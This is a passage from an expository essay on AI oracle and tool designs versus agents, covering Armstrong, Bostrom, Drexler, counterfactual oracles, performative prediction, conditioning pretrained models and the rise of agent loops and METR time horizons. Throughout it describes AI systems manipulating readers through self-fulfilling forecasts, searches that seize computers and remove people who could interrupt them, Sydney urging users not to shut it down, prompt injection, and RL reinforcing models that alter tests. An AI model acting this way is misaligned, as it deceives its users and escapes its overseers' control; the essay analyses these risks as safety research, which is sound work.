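Armstrong then argued that tools would tend to produce seductive plans. If a plan begins with a series of murders, people will stop after the first one or two, and it will achieve nothing. A tool that forecasts this will give the plan a low score and favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. A commenter noted that the same pressure could make plans more reasonable, since people would refuse the horrifying ones outright. Another objected that a tool just reports which plans score well and isn't trying to get any of them adopted. That objection works if the score is V, which assumes people follow the plan to the end. Armstrong's argument depends on a score that allows for people changing their minds, as most realistic forecasts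 would.

His short post *Tools want to become agents* (2014) makes a simpler argument. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, one of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person owns. A plan that uses the tool will usually beat one that doesn't, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without stating it, for example by having people copy the software into another design or consult the tool so often that it runs things in practice.

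Some commenters thought this was far-fetched. One argued that nobody who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells gets directions to Timbuktu, and that a tool told to do something finite and then stop has no reason to create a permanent agent. Armstrong replied that making a tool stop after it suggests a plan doesn't restrict what the plan contains. He said he could construct a toy case where his argument held, but that the question was how far it would generalise.

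The argument needs only a good planner and a wide range of possible plans. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. The argument doesn't apply to a route planner, whose plans consist only of roads, or to other planners with a restricted set of plans, though the restriction also makes them less useful. For open-ended planning, the conclusion is plausible but doesn't require a hidden scheme, because the owner can also see that a planner that carries out its own plans saves work. Another commenter observed that process automation naturally moves from answering questions to tools to agents, and Armstrong agreed that this was a good point.

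In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the danger could arise earlier, during the calculation. Software that solves hard problems searches through many candidate solutions, and a powerful search can find one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, an automated search for an oscillator circuit produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A much stronger search would also have to decide where to look, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. Its plan might begin with getting more computers and removing the people who could interrupt it. In that case, Karnofsky's first step, the calculation, would be unsafe even if the second step only displayed the result.

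The oscillator shows that the first kind of failure happens, and someone who inspects the result before using it might catch it. The second kind can happen only if the search can affect the outside world while it is still running. A program that can only rearrange its own calculations can't buy computers, however hard it searches, but one that can browse the internet and run code as part of its research might be able to.

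### Many services in place of one agent

Most of this debate concerned a single, extremely capable system. Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute and an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thought this was the wrong picture. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which advanced AI consists of many systems that each perform a bounded task.

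His main example was translation, a task that ends once the system has produced the translated text. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it could have that knowledge without having broad aims. If its developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would use the knowledge only to translate.

The model becomes general because one of the services is building new services. When a client asks for something new, some systems interpret the request and ask for clarification, others propose and build a design, and others test and monitor the result. Drexler (2019) wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop that January, that the C in CAIS "does the work of" the G in AGI. AI research is a collection of tasks too, so AI can gradually automate it as well. Progress could then become very fast without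 any system rewriting itself.

CAIS includes services that act, such as steering cars, so it is not an answer-only design. Drexler expected people to want systems that plan and act. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, he described agents as useful products that were not central to his picture. He saw no need for an AGI agent that pursues open-ended goals and transforms itself. Karnofsky had tried to make AI safer by removing the step where it acts, but Drexler kept that step and limited the task.

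Drexler gave several reasons to expect services to win economically. Customers pay to have tasks done, and a collection of services that can build any further service already offers whatever a self-transforming agent could. The agent would be harder to build and less stable, so he saw little incentive to develop one. Separating development from use also lets a developer spend heavily on building a system once, test a stable version before release, and pool the experience of every copy, as when a fleet of cars supplies millions of miles of driving a day. He also thought human guidance would survive commercial pressure, because making a product that clients will buy includes finding out what they want.

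Competition might still push people to hand decisions over to AI, but Drexler distinguished tactics from strategy. In markets and on battlefields, speed can justify giving an AI tactical control. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and people can evaluate the advice. A system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so he expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

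These arguments are better at explaining why nobody needs a self-transforming AGI than at predicting how much AI systems will do without approval. A bounded task can still be long. "Find and fix the faults in this program" has a clear end but might involve hundreds of actions that nobody reviews. The claim that agents add nothing also depends on what the buyer wants. One reader later objected that someone who just wants more money would find enormous value in an agent that could earn it by any available means with hardly any supervision.

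Drexler also proposed a way to avoid rewarding manipulation. Optimising advice for its expected results favours manipulating the client, because the advice has to be accepted to produce those results. He suggested optimising instead for the results the advice would have if the client acted on it, so that making acceptance more likely brings no benefit. This works in principle, but Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings are under this pressure, because users rate the answer in front of them and seldom its results.

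Drexler accepted that the inner workings of trained networks might remain opaque, an issue that had divided Karnofsky and Yudkowsky over AIXI. He proposed controlling the networks from outside, by limiting the information and resources each component received and having some systems criticise others' proposals. He also acknowledged that AI services could empower bad actors, and that someone could combine them into the kind of agent he considered unnecessary.

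### Predictions and recommendations

Karnofsky made a forecast and a safety claim, and either could be right without the other. He forecast that the first AGI would work like Google Maps, and that its developers would ask it for improvements and consider them without giving it open-ended authority to act. In 2023, an EA Forum user asked whether anyone could evaluate this prediction yet. His safety claim was that tools were much less dangerous than agents. He put the chance of disaster above 90% for a superintelligent agent whose goal its makers believed to be safe, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked their reasoning. If the forecast is wrong, tools could still be safer, but someone would have to persuade or force developers to choose them, and Karnofsky said little about how, beyond his call for security measures.

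His critics did not generally recommend agents. Yudkowsky expected programs to act on their own wherever human advice wasn't worth getting, but he accepted that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design. He wanted specialists in AI safety to decide, and thought they would need much the same skills whichever design they chose. Armstrong considered a tool only slightly safer than a free agent and recommended work on oracles. Bostrom came closest to recommending agents. He reasoned that if powerful search might produce agent-like behaviour by accident, it could be better to deliberately build an agent whose structure people could inspect.

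Drexler called his framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive." He described how developers already worked and advised them to continue, arguing that they would adopt safety measures more readily if these didn't slow them down. The advice is easy to follow as long as the description holds. If systems with broader authority become more profitable than bounded services, developers will have to give up money to follow it. Four years later, Drexler thought his abstract model still fitted events quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated.

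## Oracle designs meant to remove the incentive to manipulate

Armstrong, Yudkowsky and Drexler all worried that a system scored on its results could get those results by influencing the people who read its answers. Even an oracle scored only on accuracy has this problem if its forecasts can change what they predict.

Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the bank's depositors read the forecast. If the oracle announces a probability p, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.8p, because alarming forecasts make people withdraw their money. The oracle's penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't. Its expected penalty is therefore

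(0.2 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.8p)p² = 0.2 + 0.4p − 0.6p².

| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The oracle gets a perfect score by announcing that a bank run is certain, because the announcement causes the run. The forecast comes true, so the oracle hasn't lied, and it gets the same score as an oracle that foresaw a run without causing it.

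For this to happen, an oracle would have to choose its answers by their expected score, and ordinary training might not produce such an oracle. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways one could arise. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and pick the one that will score best. Market competition might favour forecasters whose predictions come true, for whatever reason. Or a model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can affect what it predicts.

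### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs and tested them under the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle maximises its reward and can earn the highest reward available by sending a message that gets people to release it. Under that assumption, an ordinary oracle always sends such a message.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Once it has answered, a random event, which they call an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, compares this with the hidden answer and assigns the reward. If no erasure occurs, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote. The rule is

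R = I_E · S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that an oracle whose answer can't affect F gets the best expected score by reporting its honest expectation. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one example.

Under this rule, the oracle gains nothing by tricking its readers, because its reward is always zero when anyone reads the answer. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody sees the answer. In the bank example, the chance of a run is 0.2 if nobody sees the forecast, so the oracle reports 0.2.

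That answer becomes inaccurate once somebody publishes it. Depositors read "0.2", some of them withdraw their money, and the true probability rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Publishing 0.36 instead would raise it to about 0.49. The operators could correct for this only if they knew how depositors respond to forecasts, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap between hidden and public forecasts in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones, where profits would be 30% higher than a perfect counterfactual forecast.

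This matters less for warnings. A regulator who asks what will happen if nobody intervenes wants the counterfactual answer, and will be glad if acting on it prevents the predicted outcome. It matters more to someone deciding whether to leave money in the bank after the forecast comes out.

The design also requires that the oracle be unable to tamper with the automatic scoring. Its reward must depend only on the current episode, or it could give an answer now that helps it later. The question must be precise, and people must be able to observe the outcome even though they never saw the answer. If they ask whether a treatment will work, for example, they must try the treatment even after an erasure. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If they did so in the bank example and published the second oracle's answer of 0.2, the first oracle's best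 answer would become 0.36, because it would be predicting what happens after people read a forecast.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The operators write a list L of answers that they believe are safe, and the oracle picks one. If the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week, they suggest the reward

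R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. The paper doesn't define r(o), but it is presumably the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With ten companies, the best choice then earns 1, the second best 8/9 and the worst 0.

This oracle doesn't require hiding any answers, but every item on the list must be safe, and each episode must end before the next begins. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so that the reply takes ten bits. They might ask two oracles for five bits each. If they can't check the first half before they get the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

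The list prevents elaborate persuasion but doesn't stop the oracle from choosing an answer because of its effects. Suppose the list contains only "run" and "no run", and depositors treat these as forecasts of 1 and 0. Then "run" is certain to be right, while "no run" is right only 80% of the time, so an oracle rewarded for being right would say "run" and ruin the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke knew about this problem and recommended questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. The bank question doesn't qualify, because "no run" is the best answer only as long as the oracle says nothing.

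The design lets people judge answers subjectively. For example, they could ask the oracle which research project deserves funding, fund both its choice and a random alternative, and reward it according to how much better its choice turned out. But scoring one answer this way requires funding two projects.

### Self-consistent and best-scoring forecasts

The same problem occurs in ordinary statistics. A lender that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave such forecasts a general mathematical treatment. They write θ for a predictive model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on its predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point Z. The performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings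 about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it minimises PR(θ). Finding this best-scoring forecast requires accounting for how each possible forecast would change the world. A model θ* is performatively stable if it minimises the expected loss on data drawn from D(θ*), with that distribution held fixed. In a simple probability forecast like the bank's, a stable forecast is self-consistent, meaning that the announced probability is still correct after people have reacted to it.

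In the bank example, both forecasts happen to be p = 1, but they differ if the true probability is 0.1 + 0.8p instead. The only self-consistent forecast is then 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², which is highest at p = 0.5. The honest forecast therefore has the worst possible expected error, 0.25, while announcing 0 or 1 gives 0.1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen more generally and that the gap in score can be arbitrarily large.

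Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. Suppose the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast chance of a run is 50% or more, and a rescue lowers the actual chance from 90% to 10%. Every forecast is then wrong, and the best-scoring one is 50%, the lowest that triggers the rescue. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case with the same features and notes that such jumps in probability are common when people act on a threshold.

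Self-consistency doesn't make a forecast safe either. A common response to changing data is to retrain the model on the latest outcomes, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions this leads to a stable model. In the original bank example, a forecaster that starts at 0.2 and updates honestly after each round announces 0.36, then 0.49, then 0.59, and gradually approaches 1. It reaches the same forecast as the manipulative oracle without trying to influence anyone. The counterfactual oracle avoids this drift because it learns only from hidden answers.

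Outside AI safety, researchers mostly treat the best-scoring model as the goal. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), whoever deploys a model usually wants to minimise performative risk, but researchers often settle for stability because it is easier to find and certify. Minimising performative risk makes sense for a company that wants its sales forecasts to come true, but for an oracle it means optimising for the manipulation that safety researchers fear.

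### Changing the score

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better scoring rule could make self-consistent forecasts score best. Their results were mostly negative. They showed that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where the only self-consistent forecast doesn't score best. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

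Oesterheld and colleagues found an exception for questions with two outcomes. If there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the world, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistency as the designer likes. These rules have to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With more than two outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

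Even the two-outcome rules leave the oracle with an incentive to influence the outcome. In one version of the bank run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The rule would favour either the lowest or the highest, so the bank's survival could depend on a detail of the scoring formula.

Hudson's design instead asks the oracle what would happen under each action that the decision-maker might take. If a forecast changes the outcome only through people's reaction to it, a forecast that already specifies the reaction can't change the outcome further. But the oracle can still influence which action the decision-maker chooses. Suppose a ministry is considering two policies, A with a 50% chance of success and B with a 25% chance. It adopts whichever has the better forecast, and scores the oracle by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happens.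 An honest oracle gets policy A adopted and has an expected score of −0.69. If the oracle claims that A has only a 20% chance, the ministry adopts B, which halves its chance of success. The oracle's expected score rises to −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

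Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. If both are honest, each gets zero whichever policy the ministry adopts, so neither gains from an easier question. The ministry can average the two forecasts for each policy or use the more favourable one. Either way, if one forecaster claims 20% for policy A and the other honestly says 50%, the ministry still adopts A, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is about −0.22. Hudson proved that honest forecasts are always an equilibrium, that every equilibrium leads to the best action, and that only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve this without ranking the outcomes in advance.

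This is the most complete answer to the incentive problem among these proposals, but its proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information, and its experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The actions also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor who asks only about restaurants could still be steered towards a particular dish. Hudson shows that repeatedly halving a long list of actions finds the best one quickly. But a bank run depends on thousands of depositors whose choices aren't on any decision-maker's list, so a central bank would probably have to keep its conditional forecasts private.

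### Questioning a pretrained language model

The designs described so far specify how to score an oracle. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, started instead from existing predictors. They suggested thinking of a pretrained language model as a model of the world observed through a camera, where the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. To question the model, a user writes the beginning of a document and lets the model predict the rest. If the document looks like the work of excellent researchers, the prediction might contain useful research.

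A test with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had also received some training after pretraining, showed that a document's framing affects which author the model imitates. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed, which is a fair guess about what an article with that title would say. When the document was presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model produced text that claimed to contain a solution, but it didn't contain one.

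This leads to what they considered a major hazard, that the model might imitate another AI. An exceptionally strong chess game would have implied a human player in 1990 but a computer in 2022. Similarly, suppose people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing a full solution to alignment within a year, and a deceptive AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing a convincing fake. If such a document appears, there is about a 9% chance that the AI wrote it. If the people's chance is only 1 in 100,000, the AI's share rises to 91%. The more impressive the request, the more likely the model is to predict something written by a dangerous system. Even a model of ordinary ability could do harm by imitating such a system, just as a person would if they tried their best to act as a hostile superintelligence.

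Self-fulfilling forecasts are another hazard. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for influencing the world, but Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't teach the model to ignore its influence either, because the text contains no cases where the model's own forecast could have mattered. How the model behaves once its forecasts do matter depends on how it generalises. They considered an adapted counterfactual oracle, in which people commit to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator gives a certain result, and the model predicts the world where that happens. They were pessimistic about this design because the model might predict that something had tampered with the generator, and other AIs in the predicted world might still be forecasting the model's answers. They concluded that the model would probably have to predict worlds with no powerful AIs.

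They would have preferred a predictor that never takes the effects of its answers into account, a property that *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls consequence-blindness. They didn't know how to train one reliably. (The related idea of consequence invariance is central to Scientist AI, a current attempt to build a predictor without goals.)

Hubinger and colleagues also warn of a hazard they call anthropic capture. A model might conclude that its data come from a simulation, perhaps one run by a future AI, and predict whatever the simulation's owner would show it next. Better questions can't rule this out, because anything a user writes could also appear in a simulation. The researchers thought the solution would probably require tools for inspecting the model's internal reasoning, but they still considered careful questioning the "safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman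 work from language models.

### Why the designs stayed on paper

No major developer appears to have built a product around these designs, and the likely reasons are practical. The companies that train the largest models would have had to adopt the scoring rules themselves, since customers can't change how a finished model learned. A counterfactual oracle would also learn very slowly. If one answer in a hundred is hidden and scored, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get a thousand scored answers, and a forecast about next year takes a year to score. Pretraining, by contrast, provides a checkable answer at every token of an existing text.

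A customer, such as a central bank worried about a bank run, would also have to agree in advance that it might never see the forecast, and that it wouldn't then ask another oracle. It could ask only questions with outcomes that a machine can check. Armstrong's contest for good oracle questions imposed this condition on every entry, and the condition excludes much of what people want from an adviser. The best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were to ask what human experts would produce if they did some difficult piece of work. This would usually save the experts' time, but after every erasure somebody would have to pay them to do the work so that the system could score the answer. A low-bandwidth oracle is easier to run, but it can't write a report or a program.

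Hubinger and colleagues' proposal had the best chance of adoption because it used existing models, and they hoped the extra cost would be modest. But it would limit a model to work that some group of people could do. It would also produce an assistant that claims to be human, because the person it imitates would say so. Hubinger and colleagues suggested fixes, such as a second model that rewrites the answers, but each fix adds work and might bring back some of the risk.

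A bigger obstacle was the training developers were already adding after pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues weren't sure that a model trained on human feedback would still be a predictor. If it wasn't, developers would have to stop using or substantially change the then-standard method for making language models useful.

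## How language models went from answering questions to acting

The first products from the companies that built language models looked a lot like oracles, though the companies didn't use the scoring rules from oracle research. OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020 and opened it to outside programmers that June. It took a passage of text and returned a likely continuation. It kept no memory between requests and did nothing until someone sent the next one. The first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, put a similar model in a chat window. It couldn't browse the web or run programs. A user who asked it for code had to copy the code into a file, run it and come back with any error message.

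GPT-3 was close to the tool AI that Karnofsky had predicted in 2012, but it worked differently inside. His tool would list possible actions, score them and display the runners-up, whereas GPT-3 had no separate list of options or scoring rule that anyone could read. GPT-3 also didn't answer questions reliably, because a question in its training text might come from an exam paper, where the most likely continuation is another question. OpenAI dealt with this in ChatGPT by training the model on examples of helpful answers and then using reinforcement learning on people's ratings.

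### The 2023 argument over who was right

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (April 2023), West asked EA Forum readers to score the old predictions. West presented Karnofsky's forecast, Yudkowsky's reply, and the essayist Gwern Branwen's prediction that AIs that act would be more intelligent and more valuable than AIs that only advise. West gave no verdict, but a commenter, JP Addison, thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". He said that a single system could do far more kinds of work than the tool camp had expected, yet was also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he would have expected so much general ability to require agency. He was tempted to call it a draw, although he thought Karnofsky's narrower claim, that AI need not be an agent, had held up well so far.

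Other commenters disagreed. Habryka pointed out that the models were predicting people, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed even rudimentary agency only when its testers coaxed it. Daniel Kokotajlo cared more about where development was heading. He said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still "basically autocomplete" and couldn't take long series of actions without people or keep learning, even though no agreement among developers had held them back. Systems that take long series of actions arrived well before his deadline, so the conditions he set for being very wrong can no longer all be met.

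Addison described the chatbots of early 2023 fairly accurately. But a product's behavior is little evidence of how hard it would be to change, and the basic change here took about ten lines of code.

### The agent loop

The text used for pretraining includes programming tutorials and records of people typing commands and reading the results. A model that predicts such text well will produce a plausible next command whenever the text so far calls for one. A scaffold only has to run it:

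```
text = instructions + task
repeat up to 50 times:
    line = model(text)
    if line begins with "RUN":
        result = execute(the rest of the line)
        text = text + line + result
    else:
        return line
```

Suppose a shop owner writes, "Customers who pay late should owe 5% extra, but the program charges them 50%. Fix fee.py." The model's instructions are to begin any command with RUN. On the first turn, the model produces `RUN cat fee.py`, which displays the file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text, including the line `return amount * 1.5`. On the second turn, the model uses that line to produce `RUN sed -i 's/1.5/1.05/' fee.py`, which replaces the wrong number. On the third turn, it produces a command that calculates the bill for a late payment of 100, and the scaffold adds the result, 105.0. When the scaffold sends the text back again, the model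 replies that it has fixed the fee. This reply doesn't begin with RUN, so the loop ends.

With the first ChatGPT, the owner would have had to open the file, paste it into the chat, make the correction and test it. The loop does all of this, but only its second turn changes anything outside the conversation. A cautious programmer could add one line of code to make the scaffold ask the owner before that turn, but the line would be just as easy to delete later.

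Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop in mathematical form. At step t the environment is in state S_t (here, the contents of the computer's files). The agent sees only part of it, O_t, such as the output of the last command, and keeps a memory, M_t, which in this example is the text so far. The model produces a plan Z_t and then an action A_t, and the environment responds:

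Z_t ~ P(Z | M_t, O_t)

A_t ~ π(A | Z_t, M_t)

S_{t+1} = Env(S_t, A_t)

The symbol ~ means the model draws its output at random from a probability distribution. P and π describe the same network, used first to plan and then to choose an action. A chatbot without tools can do the first line and describe the action in the second, but the third line requires a person.

### From the command line to the browser

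Someone connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release and tried to make it run without a person typing the commands. GPT-3 made too many mistakes for this to be very useful.

OpenAI tried something narrower with WebGPT, which it described in December 2021. Its researchers gave GPT-3 a text-only browser and a few commands, such as search, follow a link, scroll and quote a passage. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people who used the same browser to answer questions, and trained the model to imitate them. They asked people to compare pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and used that model to pick the best of 64 answers. Judges preferred the selected answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

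WebGPT took over the work of finding and reading sources, but it was still answer-only in the sense used here because it gave its user only an answer. Its browser allowed it only to search and follow links. Its designers thought that a model that could also fill in forms on websites might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source and then quote it, and that RL would reinforce this trick even if no human demonstrator had used it. This would be a modest version of Yudkowsky's 2008 worry that an oracle would rearrange the world to make its questions easier.

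ReAct, which researchers at Princeton and Google published in October 2022, added written planning. Before acting, the model could write a sentence or two about what it had found and what to do next, and the scaffold kept these notes in the text. The person no longer had to work out the sequence of steps beforehand. With one or two worked examples in its instructions, a model beat systems trained for the same tasks by 34 percentage points on simulated household chores and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. Arunkumar and colleagues consider this the main difference from earlier RL agents, which needed extensive practice for each new task. A language model already has general knowledge from pretraining, so a developer can often get a usable agent by writing instructions.

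### Plugins and Auto-GPT

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. They let the chatbot use other companies' services, including Expedia for travel and Instacart for groceries, so users no longer had to copy information from the chat into another program. In June OpenAI added function calling for programmers. Until then, scaffolds had searched the model's prose for commands, which failed when the wording varied. OpenAI trained its models to detect when a request needed an outside function and to produce the function's name and inputs in a fixed format. It advised programmers to ask users for confirmation before the software sent an email, posted something online or bought anything, but left the decision to each programmer.

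A week after the plugin announcement, a game developer named Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free scaffold for GPT-4. The user gave it a role and up to five goals. GPT-4 then proposed steps, carried them out through the scaffold and used the results to choose more. Users no longer had to write each new prompt, though by default they still had to approve each command. A "continuous mode" removed that step too. In 2011, Karnofsky had doubted that any reasonable person would be tempted to connect a planner to a loop like this. By 9 April 2023, a commenter on West's post had observed that even if a laboratory left out the ability to act, people on the internet would quickly add it.

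Auto-GPT attracted enormous interest but often repeated itself or lost track of its goal, partly because errors compound over many steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the task, a twenty-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and recover from some errors, so these estimates are too pessimistic, but compounding still means that a loop that usually fails with one model may work well with a slightly more reliable one.

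Many engineers responded by limiting how much the model decides in the loop. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a major practical shift towards scaffolds in which developers fix the permitted sequence of steps, set checkpoints and add human approvals, while the model makes the smaller decisions. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives developers a common way to connect models to tools and one place to restrict those tools and log their use.

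### Computer use and coding agents

A model can use a program through function calls only if somebody has written a connection to it. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. This let the model use ordinary software, which until then had needed a person at the keyboard. It did so poorly, completing 14.9% of the everyday computer tasks in the OSWorld test from screenshots alone, while people complete over 70%. OpenAI's Operator, which followed in January 2025, used a browser in the same way but handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details.

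Agents that browse the web and take actions face a danger that systems limited to answering questions largely avoid. Arunkumar and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The agent can carry out those instructions, whereas a chatbot misled by them gives its user a bad answer, which the user may notice.

The shift from answering to acting went further in programming than in other kinds of work. GitHub's Copilot, introduced in June 2021, was a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it suggested the next few lines of code and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which took a whole assignment, edited the files, ran the program and tried to fix what went wrong. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released a coding agent named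 Codex that May. With these systems, programmers could stop reviewing each change and look only at the finished work. Programming suits this arrangement better than a task like booking flights because tests catch many coding mistakes automatically, and programmers keep old versions of their files, so most damage is easy to undo.

### Training on the results of actions

Until 2024, developers mostly built agents by putting scaffolds around models trained to predict text and please chat users. They then began to train the models on multi-step work. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, which had learned through RL to write long chains of reasoning before answering. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, which searches the web for several minutes and writes a report, and said it had trained the system with RL on whole browsing tasks. Two months later, it said it had also used RL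 to teach o3 when to use tools.

In the simplest form of this training, the model attempts a task and a program gives the whole attempt a reward R, for instance 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The penalty that training tries to reduce is

−R × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the action it took at step t. Each term is the same −ln p as in pretraining, but the text is now the model's own output, and only successful attempts count. People no longer have to demonstrate how to do the work, as they did for WebGPT. They only have to supply tasks and a way to score the results.

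The formula makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including steps that didn't help. If the model passed by altering the test, training reinforces that too. This training also rewards the model for the effects of its outputs, which is the opposite of consequence invariance, so it moves models further from pure prediction than training on human feedback did.

Complaints about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, are consistent with this. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the model highly intelligent but poor at working out what its user wanted. He thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and reported that most users reacted negatively. Reviews like this can't establish how the model's training caused the problem, but one would expect this method to make a grader's scores diverge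 from what users want.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, introduced in its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time skilled people need for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. It runs an agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that can be written as

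p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The table uses METR's results, mostly as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported them in April 2026.

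| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 240-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) got the same long-run figure, 196 days, after switching to a larger set of tasks in January 2026.

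METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results, explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

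The individual values are also uncertain. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on its first set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of a statistical fit that discourages extreme estimates. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). Lee's figure of three hours for GPT-5 dates from after the correction.

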